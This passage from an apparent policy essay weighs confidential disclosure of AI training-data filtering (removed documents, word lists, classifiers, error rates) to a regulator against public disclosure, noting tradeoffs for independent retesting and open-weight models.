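
Confidential disclosure to a regulator would deal with most of these concerns. The regulator could examine removed documents without giving attackers a training set, and compare companies' filters without revealing their methods to rivals. The EU's safety chapter already works roughly this way, with a full report for the AI Office and a shorter one for the public.

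The public would then depend on the regulator's judgement, and a small staff might accept a weak filter without noticing its flaws. If only a regulator had seen the *Deep Ignorance* models, Rosati and colleagues could not have retested them. A regulator that kept copies of the removed documents would also have to protect them from theft, so inspecting them on the developer's computers would be safer.

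Developers could reduce this dependence by publishing the totals and error rates and giving the documents, word lists and classifiers only to the regulator. This would be especially useful for open-weight models, because people can download them in countries whose governments never see the confidential report.
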